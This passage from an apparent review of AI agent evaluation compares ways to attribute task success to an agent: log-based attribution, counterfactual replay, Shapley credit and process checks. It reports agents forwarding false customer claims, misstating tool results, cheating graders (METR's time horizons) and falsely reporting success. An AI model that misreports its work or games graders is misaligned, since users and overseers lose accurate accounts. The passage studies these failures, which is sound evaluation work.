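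Halpern's remedy is to discount suppositions that are less normal than what happened, such as a train failing to take the track it has been switched to. But it would also be abnormal for a diligent clerk to see an empty field and leave it empty, so the same filter could deny the agent credit in case 5. The equations alone can't distinguish the train example from case 5. The difference is that the agent wrote the note that is in the booking, whereas the engineer only chose a route. The last-writer rule records this difference, so it remains useful even to someone who prefers Halpern's definition.

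*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) cites a rival definition from work by Sander Beckers, in which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that suffices for the outcome. Under this definition, an evaluator could credit the agent without imagining a negligent clerk, because the agent's write was enough on its own. But the definition would need something more to withhold credit from the clerk, whose round would also have been enough.

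### What a log can show

*PartHackBench* (Yang, Xie and Xiong, 2026) uses a last-writer rule to study graders that give partial credit. Its 24 tasks have three to five goal conditions each. For every successful operation, the software logs the time, the kind of actor, the change and a snapshot of the new state, and nobody can edit the log afterwards. The software around the tools assigns the actor label, so an agent can't take credit for somebody else's work by labelling it as its own.

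At the end of a run, the software computes two vectors. For goal conditions $g_1, \ldots, g_m$,

$$c_{\text{state},j} = 1 \text{ if } g_j \text{ holds at the end},$$

$$c_{\text{agent},j} = 1 \text{ if } g_j \text{ holds at the end and its latest cause was the agent},$$

and both are 0 otherwise. To find the latest cause, the software goes back through the log to the last successful event that changed the relevant part of the state. Suppose the quiet-room task requires a note and a solved ticket, and a clerk adds the note while the agent solves the ticket. The state vector is $(1, 1)$ and the agent vector is $(0, 1)$. The task is complete, and the agent gets credit for half of it.

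Yang and colleagues then compared four scoring rules. Two scored the best point a run reached, and the other two scored where it ended. One rule in each pair also used attribution. The excess credit in the table is how much higher a run scored than an honest run that ended with the same conditions met and attributed in the same way. The last column counts the runs whose score fell, as it should, when progress was undone.

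| What the rule scores | Uses attribution | Error on honest runs | Excess credit | Undone progress detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best point reached | No | 0 | 0.252 | 0 of 14 |
| Best point reached | Yes | 0 | 0.252 | 0 of 14 |
| Final state | No | 0 | 0 | 14 of 14 |
| Final state | Yes | 0 | 0 | 14 of 14 |

Adding attribution changed none of these results, which depended instead on scoring the end of the run. Attribution did make one smaller difference when progress had been undone. Under the rule that scored the best point reached, it lowered undeserved credit from 0.504 to 0.448.

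This is weak evidence that attribution doesn't matter. On the 18 honest runs, the agent was the latest cause of every condition that held, so attribution had nothing to correct. Only four of the test tasks were designed to be sensitive to attribution, and Yang and colleagues say their evidence about it is limited to those four. In a hotel where clerks complete a third of the requests, the two vectors would often differ. The rule is bookkeeping that another team can reproduce exactly, and Yang and colleagues state that it "makes no claim of general causality".

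The bookkeeping gives odd results when an agent repairs its own damage. Suppose the note was there from the start, and the agent mistakenly deletes it, then restores it. Yang and colleagues credit a restored item to whoever restored it, so the agent earns a point for putting back what it had removed. Under the but-for test, the agent gets no credit if we remove all its actions together, because the note would have stayed where it was. It does get credit if we remove only the restoring action, because the note would then be missing. A developer who applies the but-for test or Halpern's definition must therefore specify whether they are asking about one action or everything the agent did.

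A richer log could deal with case 4. *CausalFlow* (2026), a method for finding the steps behind an agent's failure, logs which earlier steps each step drew on. For example, a tool's response depends on the call that produced it, and a reasoning step depends on the observations it refers to. If a harness with a simulated clerk linked the clerk's write to the message the clerk was answering, the agent's request would appear in the history of the note. But the faulty call in case 6 would appear there as well. A link also shows only that the clerk had read the message, and the clerk might have acted without it.

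### Running it again without the agent

The replay that tests whether a user's breach caused a pass can also test whether the agent's action did, if the harness removes that action instead. This test is unnecessary in a closed environment. When other people can change the booking, the result depends on how the harness handles them. In a free replay, the clerk reacts to the booking as it stands in that run. In a fixed replay, the clerk repeats only the logged actions. The table gives the outcome for the six cases when the harness removes all the agent's actions.

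| Case | Free replay | Fixed replay |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent writes the note | Missing | Missing |
| 2. The note was there from the start | Present | Present |
| 3. A clerk writes it unprompted | Present | Present |
| 4. A clerk writes it because the agent asked | Missing | Present |
| 5. A clerk would have written it otherwise | Present | Missing |
| 6. An alert leads a clerk to write it | Missing | Present |

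The agent gets credit under the but-for test if the note is missing from the free replay, and under Halpern's definition, in these six cases, if it is missing from either replay. Two replays are therefore enough to fill in both columns of the earlier table.

The free and fixed replays aren't always enough. Suppose the agent asks one clerk, Ana, to add the note, and another clerk, Ben, would have added it on his round if she hadn't. In the free replay Ben writes the note, and in the fixed replay Ana does. The note depends on the agent only if Ben repeats his inaction while Ana is free to react. With $k$ decisions by other people, there are $2^k$ ways to choose which ones to hold fixed, or 1,024 for ten decisions. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) uses a tree search to look for actual causes in problems like this,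 where several agents make decisions in turn without seeing everything. Triantafyllou and Singla (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, compared several definitions of cause in a simulation and found that the choice of definition affected how much responsibility each agent received.

Most recent work on replay starts from failed runs, because developers want to know what to fix. The method also works for successes if the harness removes a good action instead of correcting a bad one. Both uses require a saved state, control over randomness and some account of how other people would have reacted.

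#### Restoring the state

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use a simulated back office of an online shop. To return to the moment before a given step, their software starts from the initial state, repeats every recorded action up to that point, and checks that each response matches the recorded one byte for byte. It then replaces one action and lets the same agent continue five times. The score is the success rate of these runs minus the success rate of five runs that continue from the original action:

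$$\hat\rho = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(\text{new action}) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(\text{original action}),$$

where $Y_j$ is 1 if continuation $j$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. For a success, the new action would be to do nothing, and a large negative score would mean that the original action mattered.

Runs with an action removed must be compared with runs that repeat the original action. To select their runs, Canale and Soulis restarted 65 successful ones five times each, just before the agent's first irreversible action, and repeated that action unchanged. They kept the 41 runs in which at least four of the five restarts succeeded. The other 24, or 37%, failed at least twice in five attempts. If a developer removed an action from one of those 24 runs and it failed, the failure would be weak evidence that the action had caused the success.

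Saving the database is not always enough to restore the state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in an environment where tools sometimes fail at random. They took 24 saved states, each with a digital fingerprint that matched the original's, and continued from them with a fixed program in place of a language model. The replay differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when the failure rate was 20%.

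The saved states did not record how far the software had got through its sequence of random numbers. A restored copy restarted the sequence, so different tool calls failed than in the original run. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that position too, every replay matched.

The error was easy to miss. Five copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, so comparing them would have suggested that the replay was working. The final grade never changed, because the program retried failed calls until they succeeded. Only a step-by-step comparison with the original run exposed the error. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend that anyone who explains an agent's behaviour by replay should report how often an unedited replay matches the original. None of the earlier replay methods they surveyed reports this. The check by Canale and Soulis comes close, but it covers only the steps before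 the replaced action.

#### Controlling the randomness

Restarting a task from the beginning makes the problem worse because the new run may diverge early. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), which tests changes to what an agent can see, gives this as a reason for holding the earlier part of the run fixed. Even then, the steps after the removed action can vary by chance.

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, uses an artificial chain of four steps to show how misleading this can be. One step retrieves a value, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A later step, the action, copies that value nine times in ten and reverses it otherwise. The other two steps have no effect. The outcome is the average of the retrieved value and the action.

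In Mahale's example run, both are 1, so the outcome is 1. If the software redraws the retrieved value, the average outcome falls to 0.5. It also falls to 0.5 if the software redraws the useless step before the retrieval and lets all the later steps choose afresh, because the retrieval is one of those later steps. The useless step and the decisive one therefore appear to have the same effect. This is true of every run on this chain, so more data wouldn't help tell them apart.

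If the later steps reuse the random numbers from the original run, redrawing the useless step changes nothing, so its effect is exactly zero. The retrieval still shows a drop of 0.5. But a zero doesn't prove that a step was useless. In about one run in ten, the acting step reverses the retrieved value. In such a run, changing the value from 1 to 0 changes the action from 0 to 1, and the outcome stays at 0.5. The retrieval then shows no effect, although it influenced both halves of the outcome.

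Reusing random numbers is often impossible with a commercial model. According to *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), a hosted model's output can vary even at the setting that should make it repeatable, because it depends on rounding and on which other requests the server is handling. A model that runs alone on a local machine with a fixed seed does replay exactly. For other models, Shah reruns each changed trajectory many times and compares the spread of outcomes. So far, Shah has validated the method only on artificial problems with known answers and demonstrated it with mock tools that have no real side effects.

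With fresh randomness, the size of an effect can't identify the decisive step, so Shah picks the latest step at which a new draw still changes the outcome. Mahale compared this rule with one that fixes the random numbers and picks the step with the largest effect. The two rules picked different steps in 52 of 60 runs of the four-step chain. Shah's always picked the step that acted, while the other usually picked the retrieval. Mahale doesn't call either rule wrong, since Shah's finds the point where the outcome was settled and the other finds the step that made the difference. The choice of rule doesn't affect whether the agent gets credit if both steps are the agent's, but it does if a customer supplied the booking reference and the agent then wrote the note.

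#### Choosing what the agent does instead

Both Shah and Mahale redraw a step from the same agent by default. Mahale argues against deleting steps because that puts the system in a situation it would never normally meet. But redrawing has a serious flaw as a way to give credit, because if a reliable agent writes the note every time, every new draw also includes the note and the measured effect is zero. Mahale acknowledges this problem for any step where the agent always makes the same choice, and recommends reporting how often the new draw differs from the original.

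The but-for test therefore needs an explicit alternative, and a realistic one is for the agent to end the conversation politely without writing anything. If the harness blocks a single tool call and returns an error, a competent agent will try again. A replay that allows this tests only whether that one call was necessary. To test whether the agent was necessary, the harness also has to block later attempts and any request to a clerk.

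#### Predicting other people's reactions

A fixed replay doesn't require a model of how other people behave, because it reuses what they did. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) applies this method to conversations by changing one of the assistant's replies and then replaying the user's later messages as recorded. This method needs few resources and is repeatable, but the old messages may no longer fit the conversation. For example, if the agent no longer asks for the booking reference, the customer's recorded message still provides it.

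A free replay needs a clerk who can react to the new situation. In a simulation, the designer can write instructions for what the clerk does when a note is missing. In a real hotel, the best evidence is how clerks have treated similar bookings. If they filled in 30% of the empty fields they came across, there is roughly a 70% chance that the note would have been missing without the agent. The but-for test then gives a probability, called the probability of necessity, for that one booking.

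Having a language model read the log and identify what caused the result would take far fewer resources, but the evidence for this approach is discouraging. In *TempoBench*, Holzer, Fishell and colleagues (2025) gave models the complete rules of small artificial systems and a record of what had happened. DeepSeek R1 traced the systems forward with 96.0% accuracy per step, but its accuracy fell to 32.1% when it had to name the inputs that were necessary for an observed output. Across the leading models tested, over 94% of the errors on this second task came from naming unnecessary inputs. A judge that makes the same error might credit an agent in case 3 just because it was active when the note appeared. Newer models may do better, but a developer can find out only by checking their answers against replays.

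Not all attribution benchmarks test whether the agent's actions caused the success. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) annotated more than 1,300 runs, including successful ones. Their labels identify what led the agent to act, such as a user's instruction, but not whether the action then produced the final state.

### Dividing the credit for joint work

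When the agent and the user both contribute, a yes-or-no answer to whether the agent caused the success may be too coarse. The usual starting point for dividing the credit is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. A participant's Shapley value is the amount it adds when it joins, averaged over every order in which the participants could join one at a time.

Suppose the agent alone completes 30% of a set of tasks, the user alone completes 10%, the two together complete 80%, and none are completed when neither acts.

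| Order of joining | Agent adds | User adds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, then user | 30 points | 50 points |
| User, then agent | 70 points | 10 points |
| Average | 50 points | 30 points |

The agent gets 50 points and the user 30, which add up to the 80 they achieved together. Their separate results would add up to only 40%. The other 40 points come from cooperation, and the Shapley value splits them equally between the two.

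For $n$ participants, let $v(S)$ be the success rate of a group $S$. *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025) gives the general formula for the share of participant $i$:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The sum runs over every group that doesn't include $i$. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), which applies the formula to teams of language models, calls the result fair because equal contributors get equal credit, a participant with no impact gets nothing, and the shares add up to the total. The formula requires measuring the success rate of every group, which means four rates for an agent and a user, and eight if a clerk is also involved.

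Shah applies the same formula to the steps of a single run. If a failure needs two bad steps, correcting either one prevents it, so each appears fully responsible and their combined responsibility is about 2. The Shapley value gives each step half. In an artificial test with two such steps and one irrelevant step, Shah's estimates were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. Before rounding, they sum to 0.909; the correct total is 0.91.

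The hard part is deciding what "alone" means. In the telecom tasks of Barres and colleagues, GPT-4.1 solved about 52% when it controlled the customer's phone itself and about 34% when it had to guide a user. If we assume that the user would solve nothing without the agent, the agent's share is

$$\frac{52 + 34}{2} = 43 \text{ points},$$

and the user's is $(0 + 34 - 52)/2 = -9$ points, so the user appears to do harm. But a real support agent can't touch the phone. If an agent without a user would therefore solve almost nothing, the two share the 34 points equally and get 17 each. The user did the same work in both calculations. Only the imagined alternative has changed, and the formula can't determine which alternative is right.

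Difference rewards are a simpler scheme from multi-agent learning, in which several programs learn to work as a team. Each program receives the team's result minus the result the team would have had without it. In the example with 30%, 10% and 80%, the agent gets $80 - 10 = 70$ points and the user gets $80 - 30 = 50$. These add up to 120, although the pair achieved only 80, because the benefit of cooperation is counted twice. This does no harm in training, where each reward only has to reflect whether that program's own behaviour helped, but it means the rewards can't be read as shares of the credit.

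Several methods rely on counterfactual comparison. According to *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the 2018 method COMA compares the team's result with a counterfactual baseline to isolate the effect of one agent's action, and the recent method C3 does something similar for single messages between language models. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) masks one agent out of a finished trajectory while keeping the environment and the other agents, which resembles a fixed replay.

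Removing one participant at a time fails when two of them duplicate each other. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) describes a training method that rewards varied solutions and uses Shapley values partly to reduce this problem, which the paper calls mutual masking. If two attempts find the same solution, removing either one doesn't change the group's result, so neither earns a reward. The Shapley value divides the reward between them.

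Duplication in that sense is not the same as pre-emption, where only one of the two did the work. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a measure that takes this into account. It is based on the original definition of actual causation from 2001. Something that is not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. Otherwise, the degree is

$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of facts that would have to change before the result depended on this cause alone. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, every winning vote was decisive and each voter has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one vote became decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. Suzy has a degree of 1/2, because one fact would have to change (Billy's throw), and Billy has a degree of 0.

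Applied to case 5, where the agent writes the note and the clerk would otherwise have done so, the rules divide the credit in four different ways:

| Rule | Agent | Clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Last-writer rule | 1 | 0 |
| Difference reward | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 0 |

The difference reward gives nobody credit for the correct note. The Shapley value gives the clerk half the credit, even though the clerk never wrote the note, because it measures what each could have done. That may be the right figure for a manager deciding whether the hotel needs both of them, but it doesn't describe well who did the work on this booking.

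The clerk's degree of responsibility is 0, and the agent's is only 1/2 because a backup existed. The value of 1/2 depends on ruling out the supposition that the clerk makes the round, sees the empty field and leaves it empty. If we allow that supposition, the agent's degree rises to 1 because no fact has to change. Chockler and Halpern mention the corresponding supposition about Billy, that his accurate throw somehow misses, and suggest that one may not want to allow it. Under Halpern's later definition, however, the agent's credit in case 5 depends on this supposition.

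Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which averages the degree of responsibility over the situations the agent considered possible before it acted. Despite its name, it can be applied to good results. If the agent thought there was a 20% chance that a clerk would check the booking later, its degree of blame is $0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.8 \times 1 = 0.9$. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions out of both measures, so the agent whose faulty call set off an alert has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the note, as does the agent that asked a clerk to write it.

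## Should the grader also judge how the result was reached?

A harness has to keep the trajectory to trace a result back to the agent. A grader can then use the trajectory to check other things, such as whether the agent told the customer the right price or asked for consent before it cancelled a flight. Designers disagree about whether it should, because every requirement on how an agent works can cause an agent that completed the task to fail.

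### The case for grading only the outcome

The crudest process criterion is a fixed list of tool calls. ThinkingBox's developers at Microsoft reject it because it fails agents that take another valid route, as the reference sequences in early tests of web agents did. In the quiet-room task, for example, an agent might look up the guest first or go straight to the booking, and it might warn the guest about availability before or after adding the note. The guest ends up with the same note and the same warning either way, so a grader that insists on one order mostly tests whether the agent chose the same order as the designer.

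The problem is hard to remove completely. Gaia2's verifier ignores the order of actions when it doesn't matter, but it still fails an agent that sends the right text through the wrong messaging app.

But a process criterion can leave the route open. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a test for agents that answer questions from company records. For each question, a specification states which places the agent has to search and which records it may use, but the agent can search in any order. Suppose the question is whether anyone wrote a report after an incident. To get full marks for answering "no", the agent must have looked where such a report would be. If it correctly guesses "no" without looking, it gets at most 30% of the marks, because the search counts for the other 70%. This seems fair, since the person who asked needs some reason to believe the "no".

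### Right results by the wrong means

In one of τ-bench's airline tasks, a customer complains about a delayed flight and falsely claims to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, but then transferred her to a human colleague with a summary that called her a Gold member. The database was unchanged, as the answer key required, so GPT-5 passed. A colleague who trusted the summary would have given her compensation that the airline didn't owe.

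The case comes from *Beyond Task Completion*, by Cao, Driouich and Thomas of the travel-technology company Amadeus. (The study of terminal programs mentioned earlier has the same main title but is a different paper.) They ran three models four times on each airline and retail task, then had GPT-5 read the trajectories as a judge. It looked for six kinds of fault:

- The agent's actions broke the company's policy.
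- It misstated the policy.
- It claimed actions that it had not taken, or took actions that it did not mention.
- It misreported data from its tools.
- It ignored the customer's stated wishes.
- It left a direct question unanswered.

Let $U$ be 1 if the run passes τ-bench's own grader, and let $I_k$ be 1 if the run has no fault of kind $k$. The stricter score is

$$U' = U \cdot I_1 \cdot I_2 \cdots I_6,$$

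so a single fault cancels the pass. Cao and colleagues call a run with $U = 1$ and $U' = 0$ a "corrupt success". It is one form of false pass, meaning a run whose final state is right but which fails a process criterion.

| Tasks | Model | Original success rate | Success rate with process checks | Share of successes that were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Retail | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 56% |
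| Retail | Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Airline | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Airline | Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 beats Kimi-K2-Thinking under the original grader and loses to it once the process counts.

In the airline runs, 24% to 35% of the faults, depending on the model, were actions that broke policy. False or unsupported statements were more common. For example, Kimi-K2-Thinking moved a customer to the right flight but told him that his connection left at 5 p.m., when its tool had returned 11 p.m. A check of the database can't catch this error, because what the agent says doesn't change the database.

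*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 tasks involving regulated work in banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. Suppose a customer tells a bank about an unauthorised payment. Under Regulation E, a US rule on electronic payments, a bank that requires written confirmation must say so at that point and give the address. Two agents may file identical disputes even though only one gave this notice, and the other's customer may never learn that the bank expects written confirmation.

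Yu and colleagues turned obligations like this into 53 rules. Software checks the order of events and the agent's permissions, and a language model judges the wording. Seven models attempted each task once, for a total of 840 runs. The final state was right in 582 of them, but only 116 of those also passed every process check. The other 466, or 80% of the apparent successes, were false passes.

The grader fails a run for any one violation, however minor, so the 80% doesn't mean that four in five successes broke the law. The more requirements a task has, the more likely a run is to fail. If a task has ten requirements and an agent meets each of them 95% of the time, independently, it meets all ten in only about 60% of runs.

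Some of the rules aren't legal requirements either. The insurance tasks require the agent to read a summary of the policy before it checks whether the caller has authority to report a claim. Yu and colleagues took this order from a company's workflow and acknowledge that the regulations they cite don't prescribe it. Agents broke this rule in 47 of the false passes, and removing it raised one model's full passes from 18 to 24. Such a rule is close to the fixed sequences that Microsoft rejects, so a buyer should ask which rules an agent broke as well as how often.

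### Three time horizons for one model

How an evaluation scores illegitimate routes to success can change its main result many times over. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, summarises a model's ability by its 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

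| Runs with cheating | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | about 71 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest. METR calls none of them robust.

Counting cheating as failure measures how often a user would get honest work, but it may understate what the model can do, since a model that cheats might also have managed the task honestly. Counting it as success measures how often the model's result passes the grader. Leaving the runs out biases the success rate upward if the model cheats mainly on tasks that it would otherwise fail, because those tasks drop out of the calculation. To learn what the model can do without cheating, METR would have to block the illegitimate route and run those tasks again.

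### Doing the work, keeping the rules and knowing it is done

Judging the process can mean checking that the agent did the work, that it followed the rules, or that it knew it was finished. These requirements are easy to confuse, but an agent can meet any two and fail the third, as these versions of the quiet-room task show.

| Requirement | Evidence | A run that fails only this requirement |
|---|---|---|
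| The agent did the work | A log of who changed what, or a replay | The agent follows every rule and correctly reports that the note is there, but a clerk wrote it unprompted |
| The agent kept to the rules | Messages and tool calls, compared with the policy | The agent writes the note and reports it, but doesn't warn the guest about availability |
| The agent knew it was done | The closing report, compared with the environment | The agent writes the note and gives the warning, then tells the guest that the note didn't save |

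CXBench enforces rules strictly, but it doesn't measure how much of the work the agent did. By default, the agent drafts a change, the simulated customer confirms it, and the software that runs the environment submits it. A last-writer rule, which credits only whoever makes the final change, would therefore unfairly give the agent no credit for any of the 582 correct results, even though the software only submits what the agent drafted.

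The customer's role is harder to dismiss. The simulated customer knows the correct values and confirms a draft only if the required fields match them, so the agent can learn from a refusal that something is wrong. The process checks cover order, permissions, wording and whether the submitted fields match the confirmed ones. An agent could therefore pass them all after the customer had caught its mistake, as long as it repeated any required notices for the new draft. It would then score the same as an agent that got the transaction right the first time.

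Doing the work and keeping the rules can conflict. Yu and colleagues also tested a mode in which gpt-5.4 could submit drafts itself, which the original rules forbid. Under those rules, its rate of full passes was 0.8%, compared with 20.8% when the software submitted the drafts. Without the checks on submission, the rate was 18.3%, so almost the whole drop came from penalising the agent for submitting drafts itself. The remaining gap could easily be chance.

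In one of the airline runs, a process judge blamed the agent for something the simulator did. A customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a basic economy ticket. GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel it, change the date or add insurance, then offered her a new booking for $186. She accepted, but the model playing the customer included the marker that ends the conversation in the same message, so the harness stopped before GPT-5 could book anything. The run passed because the answer key required an unchanged database. If the message hadn't included the marker, GPT-5 would presumably have made a legitimate booking and failed.

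The judge correctly faulted GPT-5 for trying to transfer the customer after she had refused a transfer. It also faulted GPT-5 for agreeing to a booking that it never made, but Cao and colleagues attribute the missed booking to the simulator. The same thing happened in another run to a widower who had confirmed a $771 booking. A grader that checked who ended the conversation would have caught both cases.

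### When the environment stops the agent

An agent can also do everything right and still fail. Suppose it finds the correct product in an online shop but can't add it to the basket without an account, and the user hasn't supplied a password. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, give such a run full marks for process but fail it on outcome. Their grader, the Universal Verifier, reads the agent's actions and screenshots and reports the two scores separately.

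The outcome is a yes-or-no judgement of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process score comes from a list of criteria that the verifier writes before it sees the run:

$$r_{\text{process}} = \frac{\text{points earned on the criteria that apply}}{\text{points available on the criteria that apply}}.$$

Only criteria that apply count towards the score. If the task is "buy organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if there are none" and the shop has organic blueberries, the criterion for ordinary ones drops out of both totals. The verifier doesn't deduct points for login walls or sold-out products, which the agent can't control, but it does if the agent gives up after one attempt.

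It also aims not to penalize the same mistake twice. One task was to list the members of two boy bands and find the net worth of the member with the longest surname. The agent chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. It lost points for that choice but not for the next step, because it correctly found Timberlake's net worth. An agent can therefore get a high process score with a wrong answer.

Process and outcome scores can differ widely. On WebTailBench, a set of web tasks, GPT-5 passed 63.5% of the runs on process and 39.9% on outcome. Login walls and similar obstacles explain only part of the gap, because an agent can also earn most of the process points and then choose the wrong product.

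Other designers combine outcome and process in one grade. CXBench's full pass requires both, which protects a bank but fails the agent at the login wall. Flynt takes a weighted average of the scores and multiplies it by $(1-v)^2$, where $v$ is the rate at which the agent's tool calls broke access rules. An agent that breaks them in half its calls keeps a quarter of its score. Very different runs can get the same average. In one of Flynt's examples, the agent scored 0.06 for its answer and 0.64 for its search, which averaged 0.35 with equal weights. An agent with a mostly correct answer (0.70) and no valid evidence would also get 0.35. Reporting the scores separately avoids this and lets readers decide how much the process matters.

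### Did the agent know that it had finished?

An agent may turn on a lamp and then wander around the house because it hasn't noticed that the lamp is on. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, test for this with 1,000 tasks in simulated houses. At each step the agent sees one first-person image, and nothing tells it whether its last action worked. It has to end the run with a report such as "success" or "open", which software compares with the true state of the house. Each run gets two scores:

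$$W = 1 \text{ if the goal holds at the end},$$

$$B = 1 \text{ if } W = 1 \text{ and the agent ended with a correct report},$$

and both are 0 otherwise. $W$ is an ordinary final-state check.

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal almost equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of runs. But Doubao-Seed-1.8 both reached the goal and reported it correctly in 37.1% of runs, compared with only 17.4% for InternVL3.5-38B. In about half of the runs in which it reached the goal (201 of 399), InternVL3.5-38B never reported. It mostly kept moving until it ran out of steps.

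A measure of whether an agent can detect when it is done has to count false reports of success as well as the gap between $W$ and $B$. An agent that ended every run by reporting success would have almost no gap on tasks like the lamp, because its report would be right whenever the goal happened to hold.

| Model | Goal reached ($W$) | Reached and correctly reported ($B$) | Runs with a false report | Correct reports as a share of correct and false ones |
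|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 24.6% | 70% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 37.2% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 54.0% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 69.9% | 23% |

All four models have gaps of less than five points, but a report from Gemini-3.1-Pro is much better evidence than one from Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues examined closely, between 65% and 88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress. The agent's behaviour doesn't show whether it misread the scene or used the report as a way to quit.

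In one group of tasks, the agent only has to report whether an object is on or off, or open or closed. The object is in that state from the start, so the final state is no evidence of what the agent did. GPT-5.4 scored 92.8% on $W$ here and 72.0% on $B$. A guess between two options is right half the time, so 72% is less impressive than it sounds. A correct report is some evidence that the agent knew the state, but ruling out guessing takes many correct reports and few false ones.

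Chen and colleagues also tested whether better execution leads to better reporting. They told the agents when something blocked their way or an object was out of reach, but not whether the task was complete. Gemini-3.1-Pro then reached the goal 13.9 points more often and its $B$ rose by 13.0 points, so it reported almost all of its extra successes. MiMo-Embodied-7B reached the goal 3.0 points more often, but its $B$ did not rise. Claude Sonnet 4 made false reports 23 points less often, but it ran out of steps without a report 8.5 points more often, and its $B$ rose by only 0.9 points. For some models, making the task easier to carry out doesn't help them recognise that it is finished.

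### How reliable are the judges?

Most of these process scores depend on a language model's reading of a conversation or a set of screenshots. When most runs deserve the same verdict, percentage agreement can make such a judge look more reliable than it is. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 airline passes that GPT-5 had flagged as corrupt and confirmed about 95% of them. In a sample of 150 verdicts that software couldn't check, they confirmed 89.3%. The review of the 131 passes gives good reason to trust the faults the judge finds, but it can't show how many the judge missed, because it left out runs with no recorded fault. This matters for the ranking because GPT-5 was also one of the three agents and came out best. If it is lenient towards its own style of answer,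 reviewing only the faults it found would not reveal that.

Yu and colleagues did compare both kinds of verdict with those of an expert, on 120 runs.

| | Judge passed the process | Judge failed the process |
|---|---|---|
| Expert passed it | 23 | 4 |
| Expert failed it | 10 | 83 |

The judge agreed with the expert on 88.3% of the runs. A judge that failed every run would have agreed on 77.5%, because the expert failed 93 of the 120. Kappa is about 0.69, which is respectable. When the judge failed a run, the expert nearly always agreed, but the expert rejected 10 of the 33 runs that the judge passed. The judge was slightly too lenient on this sample, so excessive strictness probably doesn't explain the large number of false passes. However, Yu and colleagues used the same runs to refine the judge, and their single expert was a software engineer, not a lawyer.

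The choice of judge matters because 329 of the 466 false passes failed only on the language model judge's verdict. When Yu and colleagues replaced gpt-5.6-sol with gpt-6-astra as the judge on 720 of the runs, the combined process verdict stayed the same for 92% of them. The overall rate of full passes barely changed, but glm-5.1's rate rose from 21.7% to 28.3%.

Rosset and colleagues compared three judges' verdicts on computer-use agents with people's verdicts, using two sets of runs. The table shows how often each judge passed a run whose outcome people considered a failure, and how often it failed a run whose outcome they considered a success.

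| Judge | Wrong passes, 140 internal runs | Wrong failures, 140 internal runs | Wrong passes, 106 external runs | Wrong failures, 106 external runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebJudge | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| Universal Verifier | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier almost never passes a bad run on the internal set, but it rejects nearly a third of the good runs on both sets. Part of its advantage comes from a newer model. With the same model, WebVoyager's judge wrongly passed only 10% of the bad internal runs but wrongly failed 44% of the good ones. A designer who wants to avoid undeserved credit may accept many wrong failures, but the scores will understate what the agents achieved.

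People don't agree very well on process either. On the external runs, kappa between two human annotators was 0.53 to 0.57 for outcomes and 0.36 to 0.45 for process. The verifier's kappa with people was 0.58 for outcomes and 0.43 for process, about the same as between the annotators. Much of the remaining disagreement may therefore be about what good work is, which a better judge wouldn't resolve.

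After reading the verifier's reasons, the annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome judgements, and 31 of the 34 changes were from success to failure. Some changes corrected mistakes. One annotator had credited an agent for listing services at a parcel shop because the list sounded plausible, then found that no screenshot showed them. But a confident explanation can also persuade people to abandon a correct judgement, so the agreement measured before the annotators read the reasons is the safer figure.

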